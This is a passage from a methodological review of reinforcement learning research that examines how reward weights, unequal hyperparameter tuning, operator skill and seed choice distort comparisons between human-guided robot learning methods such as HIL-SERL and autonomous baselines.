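If competent researchers usually arrived at similar weights, leaving them out would do little harm. The evidence suggests that they don't.

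*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts can overfit a reward to the algorithm they use to develop it, so that it works well with that algorithm but worse with another. One of the test tasks was Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible. The reward has just four weights, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

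Experts also tended to judge each combination separately, although a learner maximises the total reward over time. For example, a designer might reasonably give a high score for not being thirsty and a slightly higher one for being neither thirsty nor hungry. The learner may then stay beside the water and never eat.

Muslimani and colleagues used the same game to test whether practitioners can at least recognise a good reward. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience saw how a domain expert ranked 12 recorded attempts, then chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of them did no better than chance.

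Their success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and to 95% with an additional plot. The coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between pairs of attempts. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. In the earlier example with a crash penalty of 50, a car with a 10% risk of crashing earns 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), which is more than a parked car earns. Most people would rank those two the other way round. Among the four options of success, parking, a 10% risk and a certain crash there are six pairs, and the reward gets five of them right, so the coefficient is 4/6, or about 0.67.

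Setting weights from scratch is harder still. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task like the one in Goecks and colleagues' experiment. Everyone could see an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained the same standard algorithm on each person's final reward and ran 125 test landings.

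The average success rate was 63% with the coefficient and 20% (standard error 20 points) without it. With five people, a 20% average and a standard error that large essentially mean that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The algorithm was the same in every case, so a baseline can fail completely because of its weights alone.

With so few participants, the difference between the groups is only just significant (p = 0.042). The participants couldn't train a learner and watch the result, which practitioners normally do, so the 20% probably understates what a careful team would achieve. Lack of effort did not cause the failures, since people without the coefficient adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times.

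### When the weights hardly matter

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) found much less sensitivity. They trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, in tasks such as pointing at a target or pressing the button that matches a colour. Their reward combined a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the finger's distance from the target and, in some versions, a penalty for effort.

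On the button task without an effort penalty, changing the weight on distance made hardly any difference. Selder and colleagues describe the range they tested as three orders of magnitude, but the weights they list span two, from 0.1 to 10. Any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success. They conclude that designers don't need to find one exact set of weights.

The result has limits. With a bonus weight of 0.25, the arm usually approached the buttons but failed to press them. Without the distance term or the bonus, success fell below 25%. The weight of the effort penalty had to be chosen most carefully. Weights of 2 or more tended to lower the success rate, depending on how the researchers measured effort, and most versions could not do the task with weights above 10.

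These limits suggest why the arm study and the lander study disagree. Moving the finger closer to the button also brings the arm closer to earning the bonus, so the distance and bonus terms reward the same movement and their relative weights matter little. The effort term conflicts with both, because the arm uses the least effort when it hangs still. Speed and collision terms conflict in the same way, as do most terms in a driving reward. An unreported weight is therefore most serious where the terms conflict.

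A reward weight can decide a comparison with a fixed training time even if it doesn't change the final result. In the arm study, raising the bonus weight from 8 to 100 increased the time to convergence from 12 million steps to 24 million. If training had stopped at 15 million steps, the learner with the weight of 8 would have converged, but the other would still have been improving.

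## How much can unequal tuning change the result?

Besides reward weights, researchers choose the learning algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters, before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the policy changes with each update. Tuning means searching for good values for these settings. If researchers tune their own method more than the baseline, their method can appear better even when the two algorithms are identical.

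### How tuning works

Tuning starts with a search space, which lists the hyperparameters to vary and the range for each. The researcher then picks a search method. A grid search covers every combination, which soon takes a lot of compute, since seven hyperparameters with three values each give 2,187 combinations. A random search covers a random sample from the search space, and in more elaborate methods, early results determine which settings to try next. The tuning budget limits how many settings or training runs the search can use.

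Chance also affects every run, through the network's random starting values and the situations the learner happens to meet. The researcher therefore trains each candidate setting with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, and picks the setting with the best average. The researcher then trains the chosen setting again with new seeds and reports only those results. The earlier scores aren't a fair measure, because the search favoured settings that happened to do well on those seeds.

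### The best of many tries

Suppose an algorithm's scores under different settings are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. A researcher tries several settings and reports the best score. The baseline is the same algorithm with one arbitrary setting.

| Settings tried | Average lead over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 7 points |
| 10 | 12 points |
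| 30 | 16 points |
| 100 | 20 points |

Trying 30 settings of one arm gives it a lead of about 16 points, even though both arms run the same algorithm. Most of that gain comes from the earlier settings, so if the researcher also tried ten settings of the baseline, the lead would shrink to about 4 points.

New seeds remove only part of this lead. Suppose real differences between settings account for half of the variance in scores, and luck for the other half. When the researcher re-runs the winning setting with new seeds, about 8 of the 16 points disappear on average. The other 8 remain because the search found a better setting. A similar search might have improved the baseline too, so a fair comparison needs similar tuning budgets as well as new seeds.

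The real effect can be smaller. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a method that averages 95% has little to gain from tuning. Neighbouring values of a hyperparameter often give similar scores, so 30 settings may amount to far fewer independent tries. The default setting may also be better than an arbitrary one if the baseline's designers tuned it on similar tasks.

Scores from the same settings can also cluster around two values. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard algorithm called DQN 250 times on a pole-balancing task with the same default settings. About 70% of the runs scored around 20, and the rest scored around 250. The average, about 90, describes neither group. Someone who tried ten settings that all behaved like this, with one run each, would see at least one high score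 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and might credit it to the setting rather than to chance.

### Settings that fail on new seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to how sensitive reinforcement learning is to its settings. Later experiments have measured this sensitivity in more detail.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters for each of three standard algorithms. Almost all of them mattered, since the worst value of a hyperparameter scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

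They then tuned one of the algorithms, PPO, on Acrobot, a task in which the learner swings up a two-part pendulum. The score is a cost, so lower is better. With a single seed for selection, an automated search method called DEHB found settings that had an average cost of 71 in selection but 341 on new seeds. Random search had a smaller gap, with 78 in selection and 137 on new seeds. When random search averaged over three selection seeds, the figures were 88 and 99, and using five or ten seeds did not improve the results further. Eimer and colleagues therefore warn against reporting the proposed method's results on its selection seeds and the baselines' results on new ones.

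Using many runs doesn't guarantee good tuning. Researchers had used 810 runs to tune IDAAC, an algorithm for a set of video games. On three of these games, Eimer and colleagues found that the tuning method DEHB ranked slightly ahead of the published settings with 64 runs. The lead is too small to mean much, but it suggests that a competitive baseline can be tuned with less than a tenth as many runs. The number of runs required is therefore a weak excuse for neglecting to tune a baseline that runs in simulation.

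### Re-running SAC against DDPG

SAC and DDPG have both served as autonomous baselines for human-guided methods, including GUIDE. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC reported that SAC beat DDPG on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce that result in their guide to experiments.

The original comparison used five runs per algorithm. When Patterson and colleagues ran SAC 30 times with the published settings, it scored lower and varied more than the paper had reported. The code contained an option, not mentioned in the paper, to start training with 10,000 random actions. Switching this on brought the average up to the published level. The spread came close to the published one only when they kept just the best five of the 30 runs. Selecting runs would therefore produce curves much like the published ones, though this doesn't prove that the original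 researchers did so.

The replication then gave DDPG settings tuned for the task. With these settings and no random start, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. A software bug that put DDPG at a disadvantage may also have caused part of the original gap. The tuned version also explored with a different kind of random noise, but this probably explains little of the change, because the cross-environment study compared the two kinds of noise on 28 tasks and found no meaningful difference overall.

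Patterson and colleagues consider separate selection and test runs a reasonable place to start, but they point out that error bars from the test runs don't reflect the chance that the search missed a better setting. If ten runs per setting lead a researcher to pick the wrong one, 100 test runs will still produce narrow error bars for it.

Repeating the whole search would reveal this uncertainty, but 100 repeats of a search with 30 settings and ten runs per setting would take 30,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues instead reuse the original 300 runs. For each setting, they draw ten results at random, with replacement, from its ten runs and average them. They record the highest average across all settings and repeat the procedure many times. The spread of these highest averages shows how much the tuned score depended on luck during the search. Each one still tends to be too high because it is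 the maximum of many noisy numbers, so the headline score should still come from runs with new seeds.

### One setting for every task

Researchers often tune an algorithm separately for each task. Patterson and colleagues' cross-environment study shows how unreliable the resulting rankings can be. They ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, 250 times for every setting, to establish the correct ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing much smaller samples from these runs.

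With three runs per setting, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms incorrectly 47% of the time on Acrobot and 16% of the time on Lunar Lander. With 30 runs, the error rates fell to 22% and 1%.

The proposed alternative is to choose one setting per algorithm for all six tasks and then test it with many new runs. With three tuning runs per setting on each task, all 10,000 simulated papers found the correct overall order of the algorithms. However, sharing one setting across tasks lowers scores. In some simulated papers, an algorithm's score, which is the share of all runs on the task that it beat, fell by almost 0.4. The algorithm DeepQ seemed reliable when tuned for each task, but with one shared setting it did worse than random actions on two tasks.

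A human-guided method tuned for each task has this same advantage over a baseline that uses one setting for every task. Borrowing the baseline's settings from other tasks is also risky. When the simulated papers used settings chosen on only two of the six tasks, the rankings varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting.

### What 160,000 training runs show

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied tuning on a much larger scale. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks, such as simulated robots and mazes. All ten algorithms learn offline, meaning from recorded data without further practice.

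For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the experiments covered about 200 settings, chosen using random search and TPE, a method that concentrates on regions of the search space where earlier settings did well. The whole project took nearly a million GPU hours.

One test compared six algorithms on 25 tasks, using a scale where random actions score 0 and the policy that produced the data scores 1, though higher scores are possible. The default settings of a software library averaged 0.47, and tuned settings averaged 0.93. Settings taken from the best runs on other tasks averaged 0.70, which is half of the improvement without any tuning on the new task. The library's defaults were among the good values 33 to 63% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 52 to 63% for values drawn at random. A baseline with default settings may therefore score close to the "one arbitrary setting"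 in the earlier calculation.

Tuning also changed which algorithm won. Omi and colleagues ran the original code of several algorithms on 49 datasets, using the recommended or closest available settings. With these settings, BCQ, which keeps its actions close to those in the data, outperformed IQL, another offline algorithm, but IQL was ahead after tuning.

The choice of hyperparameter settings caused more variation than the choice of seed in 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Running a poorly tuned baseline on more seeds therefore mostly measures a bad setting more precisely. On continuous-control tasks, trying 25 to 50 settings captured most of the gain in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize. Usually only one to three hyperparameters had a large effect, but which ones often changed from task to task, so tuning only the learning rate may not be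 enough.

The simplest algorithm, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded actions. Earlier studies often placed it near the bottom, but after tuning it came near the middle on continuous-control tasks. On Atari, a version that copies only the better episodes came first with 0.99 and plain cloning came second with 0.95, while the best reinforcement learning method, CQL, scored 0.91. These differences are within the margin of error, so the result shows only that cloning can match more complex methods. On the seven human-recorded datasets, ACT and VQ-BeT, which are more elaborate imitation methods, took the top two places.

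Researchers who collect demonstrations for a human-guided study can easily train an imitation baseline on them. If that baseline does badly, poor tuning may be the reason.

Researchers can also pick the best of many results by choosing which tasks to report. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of ten from 57 continuous-control datasets. In about a quarter of the sets, the winner was not the algorithm that won overall on the full 57. They also searched through sets of 10 to 20 datasets and found, for each of three algorithms, a set on which it clearly came first.

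### Tuning the trainer

Some settings of a human-guided method depend on the person, such as the delay between an action and the trainer's reaction to it. *COACH*, an algorithm that learns from approval and disapproval, has to credit each piece of feedback to an earlier action. The paper that introduced it, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), puts the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

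*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that the right delay varies with the trainer and the task. The original COACH used six time steps, or 0.2 seconds. A trainer who took 0.8 seconds to react would have needed 24 steps, and a setting of six would have credited the wrong actions. Arumugam and colleagues found that a delay of just over one second worked for their trainers in the video game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues did not fit GUIDE's delay to each trainer.

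Fitting the delay is sensible, but it is still tuning. COACH also lets the trainer choose how far back each piece of feedback should reach. The trainer can therefore adjust a hyperparameter during training while watching its effects, whereas a baseline with fixed settings can't adapt this way.

The style of intervention matters too. Stranghöner and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made short, specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. The operator could also deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot learned to recover from them. Someone who has spent months developing the method will know these techniques, while a new operator has to discover them.

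Operators often also choose where each attempt starts. In one example from *Mulligan*, 95% of a policy's failures came from 25% of the starting positions, so an operator who knows where these are can make much better use of each session. The range of starting positions can matter more than the human's help, so narrowing it until the human-guided method works is also a form of tuning. On a simulated manipulation task with a narrow range, an autonomous learner reached 84% success and HIL-SERL, which uses human corrections, reached 94%. With a broad range, they reached 0% and 2%.

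Trainers also improve with practice. The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study had already used remote robot controls, and the researchers taught them the intervention procedure before the experiment. A designer who acts as the trainer may have had far more practice from many failed prototypes.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of operator skill. People with different levels of expertise supervise a simulated robot that fails at planned moments. The researchers record when each person steps in and where they direct the robot, then simulate what happens next. Because everyone faces the same situations, differences in the results reflect the operators rather than chance variation in the robot's behavior.

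Restarting failed sessions for only one method can make it look better than an equally good alternative. Suppose a training session produces a working policy 40% of the time, with or without a human. If the human trainer restarts a failed session up to twice and reports only the last attempt, the human-guided method will appear to work 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If the autonomous learner gets no restarts, human guidance will appear to raise the success rate by 38 percentage points.

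### What if human sessions are too costly to repeat?

Researchers may object that they can't ask a person to sit through 30 settings. The strength of this objection depends on how long the task takes to train. With three sessions per setting, training would take 12 hours at eight minutes per session, the time HIL-SERL needed for the plug task, and 105 hours at the 70 minutes it needed for the spoon task.

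Human feedback takes time to collect, which is a good reason to tune the human-guided method less, but not to neglect the baseline. Patterson and colleagues even suggest that researchers who can't make a comparison exactly fair should put their own method at a disadvantage. The result is more convincing if a barely tuned human-guided method beats a well-tuned autonomous one, but a loss is harder to interpret because more tuning or a more experienced trainer might have changed the outcome.

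On a physical robot, autonomous runs also take a lot of resources. Patterson and colleagues discuss tuning in related simulations or in a simulator learned from the robot's own data. Both depend on how closely the simulation matches reality. Settings derived from other tasks, like those of Omi and colleagues, are another starting point. A short search may also be enough, since Eimer and colleagues found that, on simple tasks, searches with a budget of ten full training runs could match or beat the best single run from a sweep of 125.

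A fair tuning budget depends on what the comparison is meant to show. For a comparison of algorithms, Patterson and colleagues recommend at least testing the same number of settings for each method. For example, if one method has one hyperparameter and another has two, testing six values for the first method matches testing every combination of three values and two values for the second. In human-guided work, every pilot session, restart and change to the delay or the instructions should count as a trial, and the baseline should get at least as many trials. If the comparison is meant to help a lab decide how to spend its money, then for each hour the trainer practices, the baseline should get extra search that costs the same.

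Under either rule, researchers should fix the settings and the trainer's instructions before the final test. They should then run that test with new seeds and, ideally, with trainers who took no part in developing the method. If the method's designer is the only trainer, the test can't separate the method's performance from the designer's skill in using it.

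## What happened when human-guided robot learning was re-run?

HIL-SERL is the human-guided method that robotics researchers most often use as a reference. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint that *Science Robotics* published in 2025. Their robots reached 100% success on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Several other groups have since run HIL-SERL on their own tasks, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

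### How HIL-SERL uses human data

Before training, people steer the robot to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these images supplies a sparse reward. People also record 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, an operator takes over often at first and less often as the robot improves.

The software keeps two stores of data. Demonstrations go into the first store and the robot's own steps into the second, while the operator's corrections go into both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store, so human data gets more weight than its share of the total. If the first store holds 2,000 steps and the second holds 10,000, a step in the first is five times as likely to enter a batch as a step in the second.

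The learner estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s. For each step in the batch, it moves this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. It makes no difference who chose a, so the same rule can learn from a person, from an old version of the policy or from the current one. Researchers call this off-policy learning.

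The rule can go wrong when a person often rescues the robot. Suppose the robot drifts into a bad position, and the operator needs 30 steps to finish the task from there. With γ at 0.97, that success is worth about 0.41 at the takeover (0.97^29). The learner may assign a similar value to the robot's own actions in that position, since the only successes from there in its data are the operator's. It may then also assign a high value to the mistake that led there. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to avoid repeated long interventions that end in success, especially early on, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable.

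### What the 100% was compared with

The main baseline was HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections and ignores the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues gave it the same number of training attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of interventions per attempt. Across 12 tasks, with 100 test attempts each, HG-DAgger's average success rate was 49.7%, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for HG-DAgger.

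The baseline's human data matched the other method's on only 10 of the 12 tasks. On the other two, the baseline received no corrections and only imitated demonstrations, 50 for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and 200 for flipping an object in a pan. Leaving these tasks out raises the baseline's average only to 54.2%, so the mismatch matters little.

On those ten tasks, both methods had an operator, so the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes better use of human help than imitation does. But it can't show how much that help improved performance. On the Jenga task, HIL-SERL used no corrections. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, with a person marking whether each attempt had succeeded, and its 100% success rate was one of the 12 perfect scores.

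### What happens without the corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues directly tested the value of human input on three tasks. The table shows success rates in percent. The fourth column gives the best result from any other method that received demonstrations but no corrections.

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations | Best other method without corrections | 20 demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
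| Flipping an object in a pan | 0 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card (RAM) | 0 | 48 | 75 | 100 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 0 | 0 | 35 | 100 |

Corrections were decisive on the dashboard task, doubled the success rate on the memory card task and did not help on the flipping task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

The robot without corrections had ten times as many demonstrations, so this isn't a pure ablation. The extra demonstrations make its failure on the dashboard more striking, but the comparison doesn't show how best to use the operator's time. At about ten seconds each, 180 extra demonstrations are half an hour of recorded motion, whereas training the full system on the memory card took an hour and a half. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, although they don't always help. On the flipping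 task, plain imitation scored 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

HIL-SERL's lead also depends on which autonomous method it is compared with. On the memory card task, IBRL, which combines an imitation policy with a reinforcement learning policy, reached 75% without corrections. HIL-SERL beat IBRL, the best autonomous learner, by 25 points, about half its lead over its own algorithm without corrections.

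Luo, Xu and colleagues call interventions on the flipping task "challenging and undesirable", so the operator may have made very few. The tie on that task shows that the robot could manage without them, but the experiment may not have tested what frequent corrections would do.

### An operator who joins early, late or never

In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues rebuilt HIL-SERL in a simulator and recorded how much time the operator spent. The robot had to pick up a square nut and place it on a peg. In the narrow version of the task, the peg stayed in place and the nut started within a 0.5 by 11.5 cm strip, at any angle. The learner began with 100 demonstrations.

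They first checked the autonomous baseline. Without an operator, their version reached 90% success after 300,000 steps, while an existing implementation of the same algorithm averaged 84% over five runs, so they had not weakened the baseline. They then varied when the operator stepped in.

| Operator's role | Steps covered | Operator hours | Steps under human control | Robot's success alone at the end |
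|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 300,000 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Frequent takeovers from the start | 0 to 130,000 | 6.0 | 47.5% | 0% |
| Short bursts from near the start | 0 to 130,000 | 3.3 | 22.9% | 0% |
| Long takeovers from the start | 0 to 90,000 | 2.7 | 51.3% | 0% |
| None, continuing the session with short bursts | 130,000 to 300,000 | 0 | 0% | 78% |
| Takeovers after the robot began to succeed | 150,000 to 300,000 | 3.1 | 15.6% | 94% |

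Early help from an operator slowed learning. In the three sessions where an operator helped from the start or soon after, the robot failed all 637 training attempts it made without a takeover. The learner that never had an operator was succeeding in 26% of tests by 130,000 steps. In the session where the operator helped in short bursts, the robot started to learn once the operator left, but it first reached 30% about 50,000 steps later than the learner without an operator.

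Inflated value estimates could explain this. With frequent takeovers, 37% of training attempts succeeded, all with the operator's help. Luo, Wang and colleagues, who developed ReF-HIL, point out that a later rescue can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the algorithm credits the wrong steps because it treats every step of a rescued attempt alike. Ankile and colleagues did not test this explanation on their own sessions, so it remains a plausible guess.

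Late help had a small benefit. At 150,000 steps, when the robot was succeeding 36% of the time, the researchers copied the run and continued the copy with an operator, so both versions had the same history up to that point. The version with an operator first reached 80% success at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 without one.

At 20 steps per second, the 40,000 steps saved amount to 33 minutes of robot time. The operator spent 3.1 hours on the whole session, including about 1.2 hours before the robot reached 80%, assuming an even pace. Each of those 1.2 hours therefore saved about 27 minutes of practice. That is not worthwhile in a simulator, where extra practice takes only computing time. It could be worthwhile on a physical robot if robot time were more than twice as expensive as the operator's.

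Even this modest benefit is uncertain, because each condition had only one training run. The final scores of 94% and 90% are 47 and 45 successes in 50 tests, a gap of about one standard error. The times to reach 80% are also noisy, because a robot with a true success rate of 80% will often score six points higher or lower in 50 tests.

The harm from early help is harder to attribute to chance, but a software fault affected two of the three early sessions. The gripper setting from one takeover carried over into the next, so the operator's first action could open or close the gripper by mistake. In the session with short bursts, this happened at 56% of takeovers until the researchers fixed the fault. The session with long takeovers ran entirely on the corrected software and also ended at 0%, so the fault can't be the whole explanation. One potentially important difference from the original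 is that the rebuilt version added corrections to the demonstration store only if the attempt succeeded, while Luo, Xu and colleagues describe storing all of them there.

### When the starting positions vary widely

In the broad version of the task, the nut can start anywhere in a 23 by 51 cm area, about 200 times as large as before. The peg also moves within a 40 by 40 cm square. With 200 demonstrations and no operator, the learner never succeeded more than once in 50 tests, even after a million steps.

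The robot never began to succeed, so there was no natural moment for the operator to join. Ankile and colleagues brought one in at 200,000 steps, when the robot could sometimes lift the nut but never place it. The operator stayed until 500,000 steps and controlled the robot for 45% of that time, which took 7.9 hours. Over the 30 tests in this period, the robot averaged 2.0% success when acting on its own, compared with 0.1% for the robot trained without an operator. It scored higher than the unassisted robot in 19 of the tests and lower in none, but the improvement was far too small to be useful.

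The success rate was much higher during training, rising to 95% towards the end, when the operator was taking over in 85 to 96% of attempts. In the final test without the operator, the robot succeeded 2% of the time. A learning curve that includes assisted attempts can therefore be high even when the robot rarely succeeds alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues make the same point about the training curves of HG-DAgger, their imitation baseline.

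Human data was valuable on the broad task, but HIL-SERL's way of learning from it did not work. Ankile and colleagues' own method reached 86% after collecting 68,000 steps. It trains a policy to imitate the human-controlled steps from successful attempts, then uses a separate value function to choose among that policy's candidate actions. Autonomous learners that started from the same demonstrations and practised alone improved far less.

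### Can software make the corrections?

On the narrow task, the operator mainly made training faster. AutoSERL, Liu and colleagues' method, replaces the operator with rules based on one demonstration. It trains about as fast or faster without anyone taking over, although people still mark the successes. To reach 50 successes in 50 tests on each of the six tasks, AutoSERL needed a total of 154 minutes of training and HIL-SERL needed 237. The largest relative saving was on hanging up a correction tape, which took 25 minutes instead of 60. Given the same training times as AutoSERL, SERL without corrections succeeded in 26 of 300 tests.

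The exact times are somewhat uncertain because HIL-SERL's times depend on the operator's skill, and Liu and colleagues repeated training with different seeds only for AutoSERL on the plug task.

Three months later, Lin, Deng and colleagues used AutoSERL as a baseline in *UniIntervene++*, comparing it and HIL-SERL with their own system on five other tasks. Their system adds a scheduler that learns when to let the robot's policy act and when to use one of two helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other is a program that estimates where the objects are and carries out a plan of arm and gripper movements. A person could still step in with every method. Each cell in the table gives the success rate after training, followed by the share of training steps under human control.

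| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83.3%, 39.2% | 53.3%, 17.1% | 88.3%, 0.3% |
| Inserting a tube | 85.0%, 39.7% | 80.0%, 0.1% | 91.7%, 2.6% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90.0%, 51.7% | 88.3%, 3.9% | 96.7%, 1.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.0%, 63.1% | 80.0%, 16.8% | 86.7%, 0.0% |
| Folding a towel | 75.0%, 76.6% | 66.7%, 33.6% | 85.0%, 0.0% |
| Average | 83.67%, 54.03% | 73.67%, 14.29% | 89.67%, 0.77% |

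AutoSERL's parity with HIL-SERL held up fairly well on insertion, the type of task shared with the earlier study. On the USB plug, it came within two points of HIL-SERL with less than a tenth of the human control. Most of its average deficit of ten points comes from the ring task, where it trailed by 30 points.

Lin and colleagues describe a typical failure on that task, in which the gripper closes without catching the ring. AutoSERL guides the arm back to the demonstrated path but does not reopen the gripper, so the robot continues without the ring. This couldn't happen in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because the robot already held the object and controlled only its arm's movement. Liu and colleagues had warned that a single demonstration gives too little information to recover from many different kinds of failure, and that their method did not extend beyond arm movements.

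Poor tuning may account for some of the rest. AutoSERL uses two distance thresholds to decide when to start and stop a correction. When Liu and colleagues tried lower and higher values of each on the plug task, performance got worse every time. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they set the thresholds for their own robot and tasks.

The 0.77% figure also leaves out automatic help. Counting that help, their robot received assistance in 56% of training steps, slightly more than the 54% in which a person assisted under HIL-SERL. Software provided nearly all of the assistance, but part of the human work moved into writing the program that plans the movements. Without either that program or a person to help, success on the ring and towel tasks fell to zero.

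### When each re-run comes from a rival

All these re-runs come from researchers promoting their own methods. Lin and colleagues' comparison followed an earlier one from the same laboratory, in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). When the robot goes a long time without progress, UniIntervene looks up a promising situation from past interventions and steers the robot towards it. *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) tested HIL-SERL on robot hands with many joints, as a baseline for a method that learns finger movements separately.

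| Researchers | Tasks | HIL-SERL | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 real tasks | 100% | HIL-SERL |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 real tasks, fixed starting positions | 100% | 100% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 real tasks | 81% | 88% |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 real tasks | 84% | 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | 6 real tasks with multi-fingered hands | 14% | 98% |
| Ankile and colleagues | Broad nut task in simulation | 2% | 86% |

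HIL-SERL never beats the method its testers developed. The comparisons may still be fair, since newer methods are often better and researchers tend to pick tasks that expose an older method's weaknesses. But HIL-SERL relies on a human operator, and a team testing it as a baseline has less reason to practise using it than its inventors did.

UniIntervene is a rare example of a method tested both as a new proposal and as a later baseline. When it was new, it beat HIL-SERL by seven points, 88% to 81%. Four months later, as a baseline for its successor, it tied with HIL-SERL at 83.67%. The tasks were not all the same, but both papers included inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. On those three tasks, UniIntervene went from leading HIL-SERL by an average of 6.7 points to trailing it slightly.

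Most of the reversal came from tube insertion, where HIL-SERL's success rate rose from 60% to 85%. The first figure comes from only 20 tests and the second from 60, so luck could explain some of the change. The operator also intervened more under HIL-SERL, controlling 60% of training steps on average across the three shared tasks, up from 37%. Operators partly choose how much to intervene, and a baseline with a very active operator makes any labour-saving method look better.

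Some of the October baselines may also not have been new, in which case they were not concurrent controls. The two papers give the same human-control figures for UniIntervene on tube insertion (15.8%) and the whiteboard (10.9%), which suggests that the papers may share some training runs.

The six-point lead that Lin and colleagues report over HIL-SERL is therefore weak evidence by itself. It amounts to 18 more successes in 300 tests of already trained robots, which don't capture the variation between training runs. The collapse of HIL-SERL on the broad nut task and on multi-fingered hands is too large to dismiss for this reason.

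### When do corrections matter?

The difficulty of the task seems to matter most. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' ablation, the need for corrections grew with the number of movements the robot had to control. Flipping the object involved three dimensions of force and torque, and 200 demonstrations were enough. Inserting the memory card involved six dimensions of movement, and corrections doubled the success rate. The dashboard panel involved 12 dimensions plus the grippers of two arms, and the robot failed completely without corrections. This makes sense because a robot that rarely succeeds by chance has more to gain from someone who can show it how. But three tasks can't establish a rule, particularly as the dashboard attempts could also last twice as long as the others.

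Harder tasks also limit what the person can do. In Huang and colleagues' study, operators wore a glove to control a robot hand and used a separate device for the arm. They could not give reliable corrections on four of the six tasks, and the researchers scored those tasks as zero. The researchers then gave HIL-SERL an easier interface, in which the operator pressed a button to trigger a hand movement the robot had already learned. With this interface, the robot got its arm into position in 47% of tests but completed the task in only 14%. An imitation method that had 200 demonstrations and no corrections completed the task in 42% of tests.

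The comparison is itself uneven, because HIL-SERL began with 100 computer-generated trajectories instead of those demonstrations, and training lasted at most an hour. Still, it shows that an autonomous learner can beat a human-guided one when the operator has no good way to intervene. Corrections are most useful on tasks that are hard for the robot but that a person can manage with the available controls.

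A wide range of starting positions can make corrections less effective. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the starting position varied by at most 8 cm, and on several tasks it did not vary at all. They acknowledge that they did not test extensive variation and suggest that longer training could deal with it, but another 300,000 steps with an operator did not do so on the broad nut task. HIL-SERL scored 100% in the first plug-insertion study and 0% in the second, which fits this pattern because only the second varied the starting position. Each correction covers only a small part of a large space, and the learner has to generalise from it to positions the operator never visited. Ankile and colleagues achieved 86%, which shows that such generalisation is possible with a different learning method and a deliberate choice of where to collect data.

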